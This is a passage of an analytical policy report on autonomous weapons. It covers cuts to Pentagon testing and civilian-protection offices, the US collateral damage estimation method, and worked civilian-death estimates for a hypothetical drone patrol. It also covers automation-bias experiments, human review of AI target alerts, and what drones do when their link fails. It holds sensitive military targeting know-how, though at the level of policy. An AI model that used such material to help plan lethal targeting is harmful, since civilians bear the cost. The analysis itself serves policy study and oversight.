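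For offensive weapons, it seems best to require both a fixed minimum standard and a comparison with human performance. The minimum limits the total harm, and the comparison prevents a commander from using a machine where people could feasibly do better, which Sari argues would generally be unlawful anyway. For missile defence, the human comparison may be almost meaningless because a person can't react in time. Officials instead have to weigh the system's expected mistakes against the missiles that would get through without it.

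### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the services' tests of major weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the director also evaluates whether the autonomous weapons on the office's oversight list have met testing standards, and directs much of the retesting after changes.

Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office in May 2025. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported a drop from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Former officials told the outlet that the office's second opinions might get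 worse but safety might not suffer. The military services still run their own tests.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more worried a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In an August letter on the U.S. Senate (2026) website, members of both armed services committees listed GAO's figures. Authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes under oversight from 265 to 173. Each post therefore had to cover nearly six programmes, up from about two. (Defense One's lower starting figure counts people in post.)

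The reorganisation also ended the office's contractor support from IDA, which managed its raw test data, and staff lost access to the central data for about two months. GAO was concerned that the services might use fast prototyping routes to avoid operational tests. In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 projects on one such route. Directive 3000.09 requires tests whatever the route, but fewer people outside the programmes can now notice if a service skips them.

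Outsiders also have less information about the office's work. As of May 2026, the office had not sent Congress an overdue report on the effects of the cuts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July, its unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website.

The rules for testing are also changing. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising test policy, including involving testers earlier and using digital twins (detailed computer models of a system). The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The committee members wrote in August that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI by early October, to be published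 only "where appropriate", so the public may never see them.

These changes make an official test result less informative unless the reader knows who checked it, though they do not show that any particular weapon is unsafe. The official who approves a weapon should ask whether anyone outside the programme has examined the raw data, including the failures.

### Keeping authority within the tested conditions

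An autonomous weapon should have authority to attack only in conditions covered by its testing. Directive 3000.09 supports this limit by requiring commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and certification. Many of the limits in the written grant can therefore come from the test report. If testers measured the patrol software's error rates only on rural roads, in daylight and dry weather, the drones might be allowed to attack on their own in those conditions but need a person's approval at dusk, in rain or in a town.

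Some changes are harder to spot. Tan describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance had detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If testers used only intact formations, they have no evidence of how well the drones can identify each of those tanks separately, so the drones' authority to attack should end when the formation breaks up.

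A weapon may not detect that the local lorries are unlike any in its training data, and Davidovic and Regan warn that its operators may not notice this either. The most important limits should therefore depend on things the weapon can measure reliably or people can check before launch.

No test will match a mission exactly, so someone has to judge whether the differences matter. A valley with the same roads and traffic as the tested one may need only a short check, while a city would need new tests. Whoever wants to extend the weapon's authority should have to show that the old results still apply. If they cannot, the drones should do no more than search the new area.

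## Estimating harm to civilians

A drone that correctly identifies a launcher can still kill people near it. The US military estimates such harm before many attacks, and it has often required a more senior commander's approval when the estimate was high. An army could similarly limit an autonomous weapon's authority, but its estimate would also have to include people the weapon might attack by mistake.

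### The US estimation method

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) reduces the procedure to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
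5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

To answer them, analysts work through up to five levels, drawing a danger area around the target at each of the first four.

| Level | What analysts do |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Check that the target is identified and lawful, then look for civilian objects in a danger area wide enough for almost any non-nuclear US weapon |
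| 2. General analysis | Redraw the area for guided weapons as a class |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Redraw it for the kind of weapon planned |
| 4. Refined analysis | Consider how strong the nearby buildings are, and restrict how the weapon is used |
| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure |

If the danger area contains no civilian objects, the rating is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise analysts move to the next level, where a smaller danger area usually comes with tighter restrictions on the attack. An attack rated "low" can still harm civilians, because at the first three levels an unprotected person standing just outside the danger area may have almost a 10 percent chance of a serious wound.

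The casualty estimate at level 5 is simple arithmetic. If a quarter of a 1,500-square-foot house lies in the danger area, and a reference table gives eight people per 1,000 square feet for such houses at night, about three people would be in the affected part. Analysts multiply that number by 1 or 0.25, depending on the building and the weapon, so the estimate is 3 or 0.75 casualties.

The commander then compared the estimate with a cutoff in the rules of engagement. If the estimate was higher, the decision went up the chain of command, in some cases as far as the president, according to the trade publication Defense Daily.

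The Pentagon dropped numerical cutoffs in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the military had not found them "either effective or useful". The rest of the method remains in use. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers all five levels and cites a July 2024 edition of the instruction. That edition does not appear to be public, so it is unclear how the estimate now determines who must approve an attack.

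### A precedent for machine authority

Cutoff values began as a way to delegate decisions. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house on October 7, 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A military lawyer blocked the strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and US Central Command then looked for limits that leaders could agree on in advance. With a limit of six civilians, a commander could strike when four were at risk without first debating it.

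An autonomous weapon could have authority on similar terms. In the patrol example, the drones might attack on their own only where they detect nobody in the danger area, ask a duty officer if one or two people are at risk, and refer anything worse to the commander. Authority would then depend on the possible harm rather than the type of weapon, so the same drone could be allowed to attack on its own in open desert but need approval ten minutes later at the edge of a town.

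However, an officer who was allowed to strike when expected civilian harm was below the cutoff could still decide not to. If engineers made the same cutoff the software's only condition, the weapon would carry out every attack below it. The software therefore also needs to require a reason for attacking.

The American limits varied widely over time and with the target's importance. Defense Daily reports a limit of 30 civilian casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until late 2016. Gersten, who later helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

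Gersten also said that when he asked Central Command for permission to exceed a limit, he got it "100 times out of 100". The limits may still have had an effect, because Gersten chose which requests to make and may not have bothered with weak ones. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that cutoffs were useful because they forced commanders to discuss what harm was acceptable.

### When the limit is high

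Immediately after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) summarises the New York Times investigation that revealed the change. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to the Australian outlet Country News. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but told the Times its methods had consistently followed the law.

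The limit covered strikes on relatively low-level Hamas members. For comparable targets in the campaign against Islamic State, American commanders would typically have had a limit of zero. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the investigation used Airwars' count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The looser rules probably contributed to these deaths, but the count is not enough to determine how much, because Israel was also bombing a crowded territory very intensively.

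A limit on each strike does not limit the total. If each strike may put up to 20 civilians at risk, a hundred strikes could put 2,000 at risk without anyone senior deciding that 2,000 was acceptable. The danger is greater with autonomous weapons because they could carry out many strikes before a person reviewed the results. A grant of authority should therefore also cap the expected harm of the whole mission.

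Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that lower cutoffs led to better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the zero limit backfired because it prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Both effects could be real. Woods was describing harm from the strikes themselves, while the harm Deptula described depends on what the enemy does in the extra time, which is much harder to measure.

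### What the estimates leave out

The US method does not count civilians whose presence analysts can't predict, such as people driving past or walking down the street. In the patrol example, these are probably most of the civilians at risk. Analysts also assume the weapon will work as designed and leave out secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition.

A US airstrike in Mosul on March 17, 2017 shows how much such gaps can matter. The strike targeted two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon's investigation, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had kept drones from filming the building for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. Because the estimate left them out, even a cutoff of zero expected civilian deaths would not have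 stopped the strike.

Mistaken identity is an even larger gap. A footnote in the 2015 instruction says that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) says the same. Analysts are supposed to stop if nobody has positively identified the target. Once someone has, they estimate the harm assuming the identification is right. In Minab, an analyst who trusted the record that labelled the school as part of a naval base would have had no reason to count the pupils.

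The footnote uses "collateral damage" loosely. Strictly, the term covers incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target, such as the death of a pedestrian when a real launcher explodes. If a family dies because software mistook their car for a launcher, that is an unintended engagement. Preventing it would require better identification, whereas a smaller warhead might be enough to save the pedestrian.

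### The expected toll of the patrol

Suppose each vehicle that the drones attack by mistake has two people in it, and both die. Suppose also that each attack on a real launcher kills 0.1 bystanders on average, or one person in every ten attacks. With a detection rate of 95 percent, the expected results for one patrol are:

| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles attacked by mistake | 9.95 | 0.50 |
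| Deaths in those vehicles | 19.9 | 1.0 |
| Launchers attacked | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Bystanders killed near launchers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total civilian deaths | 20.4 | 1.5 |
| Civilian deaths per launcher attacked | 4.3 | 0.3 |

At the higher false-alarm rate, mistaken attacks cause 98 percent of the deaths. Halving that rate would save ten lives per patrol, compared with about one life every four patrols from halving the harm to bystanders. At the lower rate, mistaken attacks still cause about two-thirds of the deaths, but protecting bystanders matters much more than at the higher rate.

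An analyst who assumed that every target was correct would estimate 0.1 deaths per attack. At the higher false-alarm rate, the true average is 1.4, or fourteen times as many. An estimate for an autonomous weapon therefore has to include the chance that the target is wrong, using error rates measured in similar conditions. (The table leaves out bystanders near the wrongly attacked vehicles. If they died at the same rate as those near launchers, they would add about one death at the higher false-alarm rate.)

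A commander who looks only at recent results can also underestimate the average number of mistaken attacks. At the lower rate, if errors are independent, about 61 percent of patrols would involve no mistaken attack, so several such patrols would be weak evidence that the drones were safe.

### Why proportionality resists calculation

The patrol calculation estimates how many civilians would die, but it does not show whether that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

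Military advantage and human lives have no common unit, so nobody can derive the number of bystanders that one launcher is "worth". A figure such as the patrol's nine-to-one ratio is therefore a policy choice.

Cutoff values limit expected civilian deaths without weighing them against military advantage. An attack that would probably kill 19 civilians to destroy one supply truck is within a limit of 20, but it is almost certainly unlawful. An attack that would kill one civilian and stop a missile from hitting a crowded port is probably lawful, even though it exceeds a limit of zero. As Deptula pointed out, the law can permit a strike even when civilian deaths are nearly certain. A cutoff is better used to decide when to ask a person than to decide whether an attack is lawful.

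Military advantage also changes during an operation. Suppose the launchers threaten ships that are evacuating troops from a port. Destroying a launcher at ten o'clock could save hundreds of lives, but if the last ship leaves at eleven, destroying it at noon brings a smaller advantage. The drone could respond to this change only if somebody sent it an update or had set the mission to end at eleven.

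### Judging in advance or attack by attack

The case for letting a commander judge proportionality in advance is that commanders already do so. Someone who fires a missile at a distant target has to weigh the harm before launch and often can't change the decision during flight. On a short mission in a small area against one kind of target, conditions may vary so little that one judgement can cover every likely attack. A commander with time to plan may also judge better than an operator who has ten seconds to approve a strike.

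Opponents reply that the commander does not know the most important facts before take-off, such as whether a launcher will be in an empty field or beside a bus, and how much destroying it will still matter by then. An average estimate for the whole patrol does not solve this problem, because an excessive attack is unlawful even if the other attacks harm nobody. The commander also cannot call off an attack that has become excessive without learning of the change.

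Having a human judge each attack separately does not guarantee a good result either. In Mosul, an officer judged the strike individually but lacked the most important fact, which was how many civilians were there. The investigating officer concluded that the first officer's assessment "would have been drastically different" had he known.

Judging attacks in advance seems defensible if even the least valuable target, in the worst place the limits allow, would justify the expected harm to civilians. For the patrol, the commander could end the mission when the last ship leaves and forbid attacks near buildings, where the camera may not see people. The drones would also have to hold fire if they detected anyone in the danger area. If limits like these would leave too few targets, or if the military advantage could change from minute to minute, a person should judge each attack.

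None of this would justify the patrol at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Most of the people it killed would be in vehicles whose destruction brings no military advantage, so there would be nothing to weigh against their deaths. The failure is in distinguishing civilians from military targets.

### Does autonomy save civilians?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could reduce civilian deaths. A machine does not shoot out of fear or revenge, and a drone can wait for a clearer view without risking a crew. If misidentification causes most incidents, better recognition could prevent many of them. The human record also gives the argument some support, since people chose the targets in both Mosul and Minab.

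But human failures do not show that machines would do better. In the older Maven figures, human analysts did better than the software, and overreliance on AI reportedly contributed to the Minab strike. But these cases are imperfect evidence against autonomy, because Maven supports human decisions and does not attack targets itself. A radar-hunting weapon over open sea might well cause less harm than a crewed aircraft, even if a vehicle-hunting drone in a town causes more.

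A fair test would compare civilian deaths on similar missions carried out by people and by machines. Marc Garlasco, a former United Nations investigator who once worked on US targeting, told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years he had not seen the Pentagon compare its predictions of civilian deaths with the actual numbers. He recalled using old census figures for targeting in Iraq in 2003.

The Pentagon's spokesman said it was "generally not practical" to isolate the effect of one estimation tool, because so many other things influence civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said such statistics were practical and necessary because actual harm differed from the predictions. The spokesman's objection has some merit, since deaths also depend on what the enemy does. But without comparing predicted and actual harm, nobody can tell whether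 the estimates are systematically too low, or whether a new weapon has improved on them.

More frequent attacks could also offset greater accuracy. Fourteen patrols at the lower false-alarm rate would kill about as many civilians as one patrol at the higher rate. Cheap drones make the extra patrols easier to fly, and greater confidence in the weapon might lead commanders to use it in places they would otherwise avoid. Whether autonomy saves civilians therefore depends on policy as well as accuracy.

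### Cuts to US civilian-protection work

The Pentagon had begun building a system for learning from civilian harm. Its 2022 action plan contained 133 actions, and officials assigned around 200 people to the work, according to ProPublica. Some acted as a "red team" that challenged proposed strikes.

In early 2025, Hegseth asked senior commanders about cutting the civilian-protection programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that he offered three options, the mildest of which would have removed 65 percent of the staff. Nine commanders chose the mildest option, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command, which wanted to keep all 16 of its staff, warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Ismay and Khan's *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*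 reports that in March 2025 officials told employees that the Pentagon's civilian-harm policy office and its training centre would close.

When the war with Iran began, about two dozen people remained in the programme, some part-time. The training centre survived, but its staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant could help a small staff search reports faster, but it would still need reliable records of past harm.

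The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. The Pentagon then ended funding for a shared data platform that was due to start work that October, and by the end of the fiscal year it had fully met none of the objectives. Some of the problems, including slow hiring and weak oversight, predated Hegseth. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer comply with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the recommendation to write a compliance plan.

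Civilian deaths attracted more attention after the cuts. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, most of them in two strikes during that spring's air campaign in Yemen. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the figure excludes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific.

*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the reversal contributed to more civilian casualties. Central Command's warning makes this plausible, but it is hard to prove for any particular strike. The Yemen campaign came soon after the cuts began, and the outdated record behind the Minab strike was years old. More specialists might have caught that error, but the commanders who ignored the database warnings might have ignored them too.

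The Pentagon may restore part of the programme. In April 2026, its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed 70 full-time posts, about 35 percent of the original number, and the commanders Hegseth had polled supported the plan. But *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States stayed away from a September meeting of a multinational civilian-protection group it had co-founded.

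For autonomous weapons, the loss of people and data would matter most after an attack. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike, according to officials cited by 凤凰网, but the government had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September. If nobody investigates the wreckage after a patrol, a commander who approved it on an estimate of 1.5 civilian deaths might never learn that it killed 20.

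## Checking whether human oversight would work

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the patrol would kill about 20 civilians, nearly all of them in vehicles that the software mistook for launchers. A person could check each alert before the drones attack. The number of lives this saves depends on how often the reviewer catches the software's mistakes, and even a conscientious reviewer may catch few of them.

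### What a reviewer needs

On April 17, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, two American F-15Es went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched a missile that a weapons officer steered using the picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later clearly showed a church and nothing identifiable as a radar.

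Scharre uses this episode to distinguish three jobs that people do in an attack: operating the weapon, judging whether the attack is right, and acting as a "fail-safe" who can halt it if something has gone wrong. Software can operate the weapon while a person keeps the other two jobs, but only if that person has what the officer had.

| Requirement | In the F-15E | How it could be missing on the patrol |
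|---|---|---|
| Time | Nine seconds between a clear picture and the decision | Six alerts arrive in one minute |
| Independent information | A live picture, separate from the coordinates that headquarters had supplied | The reviewer sees only the software's label and score |
| Understanding of the system | The officer was steering the missile and knew how it would respond | Nobody has told the reviewer that the software confuses crane lorries with launchers |
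| Power to stop it | Direct control until impact | The order to abort arrives after the missile does |
| No penalty for refusing | The officer could throw away a missile on a personal judgement | A superior counts every rejected alert as a missed target |

An official can check each of these before approving a system by timing reviews, looking at the reviewer's screen and testing the abort command over a poor radio link. Penalties for refusing are harder to detect because nobody writes them down, but a long run of approvals can be a clue. About two-thirds of the patrol's alerts are false, so if a reviewer approves ten in a row, the chance that all ten are launchers is about one in 80,000.

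Whether a supervisor can stop a weapon also depends on where the supervisor is. Scharre points out that crews on ships and bases can physically disable their automatic guns. Someone supervising drones from a distance can only send a software command, and a fault or cyberattack that causes mistaken attacks might also block that command.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system gave no alert. On the patrol, a reviewer might approve an attack on a lorry because the software labelled it a launcher, or fail to notice a family beside a real launcher because the software gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

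*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

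Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. If they are right, a short introductory course could make reviewers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it can't show what a course would do.

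Switching also isn't always a sign of bias, because some of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report giving the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to count all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that cadets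 followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. This suggests that training may reduce automation bias, but the cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent, and the public had taken part three years earlier. A better test would train some cadets and not others.

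The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably far too high, because the researchers counted a rejection whenever someone kept their first answer. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included people who had already agreed with the advice.

Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer on the patrol would see a vehicle only because the software had already called it a launcher, which could make the software's answer harder to disagree with. One way to hide that answer is to mix in vehicles the software did not flag and ask the reviewer to classify them all. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective remedies get people to verify outputs independently, and that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

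More accurate software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, there would be one false alert every two patrols, and a reviewer who had approved nine real launchers in a row might hardly look at the tenth vehicle.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Automation bias is a good example. It is an objection to relying on people who approve a machine's suggestions, but it does not justify removing the reviewer, as some people conclude it does, because a weapon that attacks without approval acts on every false alert.

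### The USS Vincennes

People can also misread correct data. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The ship's Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and one associated it with a military code. The captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

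Kahn and colleagues describe this as a crew rejecting the system's correct identification of a civilian airliner. The Navy's investigation supports the slightly weaker claim that the system supplied accurate data and people under extreme stress misinterpreted them. In both accounts, humans were in the loop and had correct information and far more time than most proposals for human review would guarantee.

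The Patriot crews in 2003 made the opposite mistake when they trusted a wrong classification, so no general rule to believe the machine or to believe the person would have prevented both disasters. It seems safer to require agreement between the two before an offensive attack, and to make any disagreement visible. A reviewer on the patrol who has just heard that a launcher is about to fire may see a blurred lorry as a launcher, so the screen should show evidence against an attack as prominently as evidence for it.

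### What a reviewer adds to the patrol

Suppose a good reviewer rejects 80 percent of the patrol's false alerts and a weak one rejects only 30 percent. Both also mistakenly reject 5 percent of the true alerts. With the same assumptions about deaths as before, the expected results at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent are:

| | No reviewer | Weak reviewer | Good reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers attacked | 4.75 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
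| Other vehicles attacked | 9.95 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of attacks that hit launchers | 32% | 39% | 69% |
| Civilian deaths | 20.4 | 14.4 | 4.4 |

The good reviewer saves 16 lives per patrol in exchange for about a quarter of a launcher, and even the weak one saves six. An official who knew only that the patrol had a human in the loop could not tell which result to expect.

Neither reviewer makes the attacks acceptable under the patrol's nine-to-one ratio, which requires at least a 90 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher. To reach an average of 90 percent, a reviewer would have to reject about 95 percent of the false alerts. Adding a second, equally good reviewer would raise the average to 91 percent, but only if their errors were independent, which is unlikely when both see the same blurred picture.

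Testers must measure the reviewer's rejection rate on the software's own false alerts. These are the lorries that look most like launchers to the software, so a person who recognises 99 percent of ordinary lorries may do much worse on them. Testers could mix 50 recorded false alerts with correct ones and count how many of the false alerts the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer rejects 40, the best estimate of the rejection rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 66 to 90 percent. The share of attacks that hit launchers would then be between 57 and 82 percent. The test should also use tired reviewers, since a two-hour patrol may come at the end of a long shift.

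On this patrol, time should not be the main difficulty. The software produces about 15 alerts in two hours, or one every eight minutes, and a drone can follow a vehicle while someone studies it. Alerts can still bunch together. If they arrive at random and each review takes two minutes, there is a 22 percent chance that another alert arrives during a review. The grant should therefore say that an unreviewed alert does not lead to an attack, however long it waits.

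The comparison changes if an army uses software mainly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 were presumably doing routine work that software does better, but some might also have noticed a mistake.

### How much damage before someone can stop it

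Scharre's argument for keeping a person involved concerns what happens after a mistake, so it does not depend on people making fewer mistakes than machines. He defines "damage potential" as the harm a weapon that has failed could do before a person could correct it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long correction takes.

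He compares weapons that could use the same radar-seeking sensor. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or suspected radar. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has many more chances to misidentify something as a target. Each can hit only one wrong target per launch. A reusable drone with the same sensor and several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each target, the drone's errors would usually stop after the first wrong strike.

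The patrol's numbers make the difference concrete. Suppose a fault causes the software to class every vehicle as a launcher. The drones examine 1,000 vehicles in two hours, or about eight a minute. If they attack as fast as they examine, the number of vehicles they hit depends almost entirely on who can stop them, and when:

| Arrangement | Vehicles attacked |
|---|---|
| A person approves each attack, and refuses more after one mistake | 1 |
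| A supervisor stops the drones after 30 seconds | About 4 |
| A supervisor stops them after 3 minutes | 25 |
| Nobody can stop them for an hour | About 500 |
| Nobody can stop them for an hour, but the grant allows only six attacks | 6 |

The limit on attacks needs no radio link, but it would not help if many patrols with the same fault were flying at once. Scharre therefore wants armed forces to add up the potential damage from all weapons of one type in use at the same time.

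Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail so rarely that it would still do less harm overall, but doubts that anyone could know this in advance. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The loss of a second shuttle, fewer than 100 missions later, suggests that the engineers were closer.

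A more serious difficulty is that someone has to recognise the failure. A supervisor will notice if the drones suddenly attack every car on a road. But at the patrol's ordinary false-alarm rate, they attack a wrong vehicle about every 12 minutes, and a burning lorry may look much like a burning launcher from above. The argument therefore works best for sudden, obvious faults. Steady errors that look like successes may never be corrected afterwards, so the person approving each attack has to catch them beforehand.

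Scharre also thinks human approval often adds little delay. People on foot move slowly, so a weapon that defends against them could usually wait a few seconds for approval. Even some defences against rockets and mortars have time for it. The US C-RAM system, which protects bases, tracks incoming rounds and automatically marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, but an operator confirms each target before the system fires. But at least 30 countries have defensive weapons with modes that do not wait for approval, because a large attack could come too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

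### Whether five seconds is enough

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Human approval would be the default, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify doing so. Commanders could waive the decision window when a mission required it, but Congress would have to be notified. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

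ARI's five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people understand a situation. In less than about three seconds, people cannot form even a minimal picture of what is going on. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. Five seconds is a compromise between the two, and ARI calls it a precondition for judgement rather than a guarantee. One of the two studies it cites for these figures measured, in a laboratory, how long people in automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. Deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher, and who is near it, could well take longer.

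The paper's five-second window also conflicts with its own claim that an operator cannot process and override the system's recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. ARI takes the ten-second figure from the Patriot shootdowns, but the British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still fired.

More time does little to help someone who lacks the skill or information to use it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had no time limit in the practice rounds and still scored close to chance. The F-15E officer needed only nine seconds, but the picture was clear and showed something obviously wrong.

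The proposal also does not say what happens if the five seconds run out without a response. A distracted reviewer would delay an attack if the weapon needs a person's approval, but would allow one if the weapon attacks unless somebody objects. A five-second delay alone would therefore not keep humans in the loop, which is how ARI presents the purpose of its rule. A law should state that the weapon may not attack unless a person approves.

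Whether human review catches a system's mistakes depends partly on how reviewers use the time they have. Israel's Lavender system helped the Israeli military find suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the magazine's sources, the main check was that the person was male. That check could catch a woman whom the system had flagged by mistake, but not a man with no link to an armed group.

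The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues also think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

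The two accounts differ on the facts, but each describes a way oversight could fail. A reviewer who approves targets too quickly may be biased towards the machine. If the reviewer is instead following an order to accept weak evidence, the problem is not bias, and more training or more time for each review would not help. Anyone inspecting such a system should therefore ask for both the time spent on each review and the written rule for approving a target.

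A fixed minimum review time is still useful because it rules out arrangements in which review is physically impossible. For an offensive system, though, the army should set the actual window by testing how long reviewers need to reach the required rejection rate. On the patrol, five seconds per alert would take little more than a minute of human attention over two hours. A full minute per alert would take about 15 minutes, which seems a small amount of time to spend to avoid most of the wrongful attacks.

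### When the link fails

A reviewer can do nothing if the radio link fails, so the grant has to state in advance what the weapon will then do.

| The drone's response | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop attacking but keep watching | No attack happens without approval, and the mission can resume when the link returns | The enemy can protect its launchers with a jammer, and may shoot down the waiting drone |
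| Return to base | The army keeps the drone and can look for a fault | The launcher escapes, and jamming may also disrupt the drone's navigation |
| Continue, but attack only targets that a person has approved | This is close to how a guided missile behaves after launch | Civilians may have arrived since the approval |
| Continue and attack new targets | The mission survives jamming | Nobody checks for false alerts, and the enemy can trigger this mode |

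Scharre calls a system "fail-safe" if, after losing contact, it attacks only pre-approved targets and defends itself only by non-lethal means, such as jamming. A "fail-dangerous" system may also use limited lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets as well.

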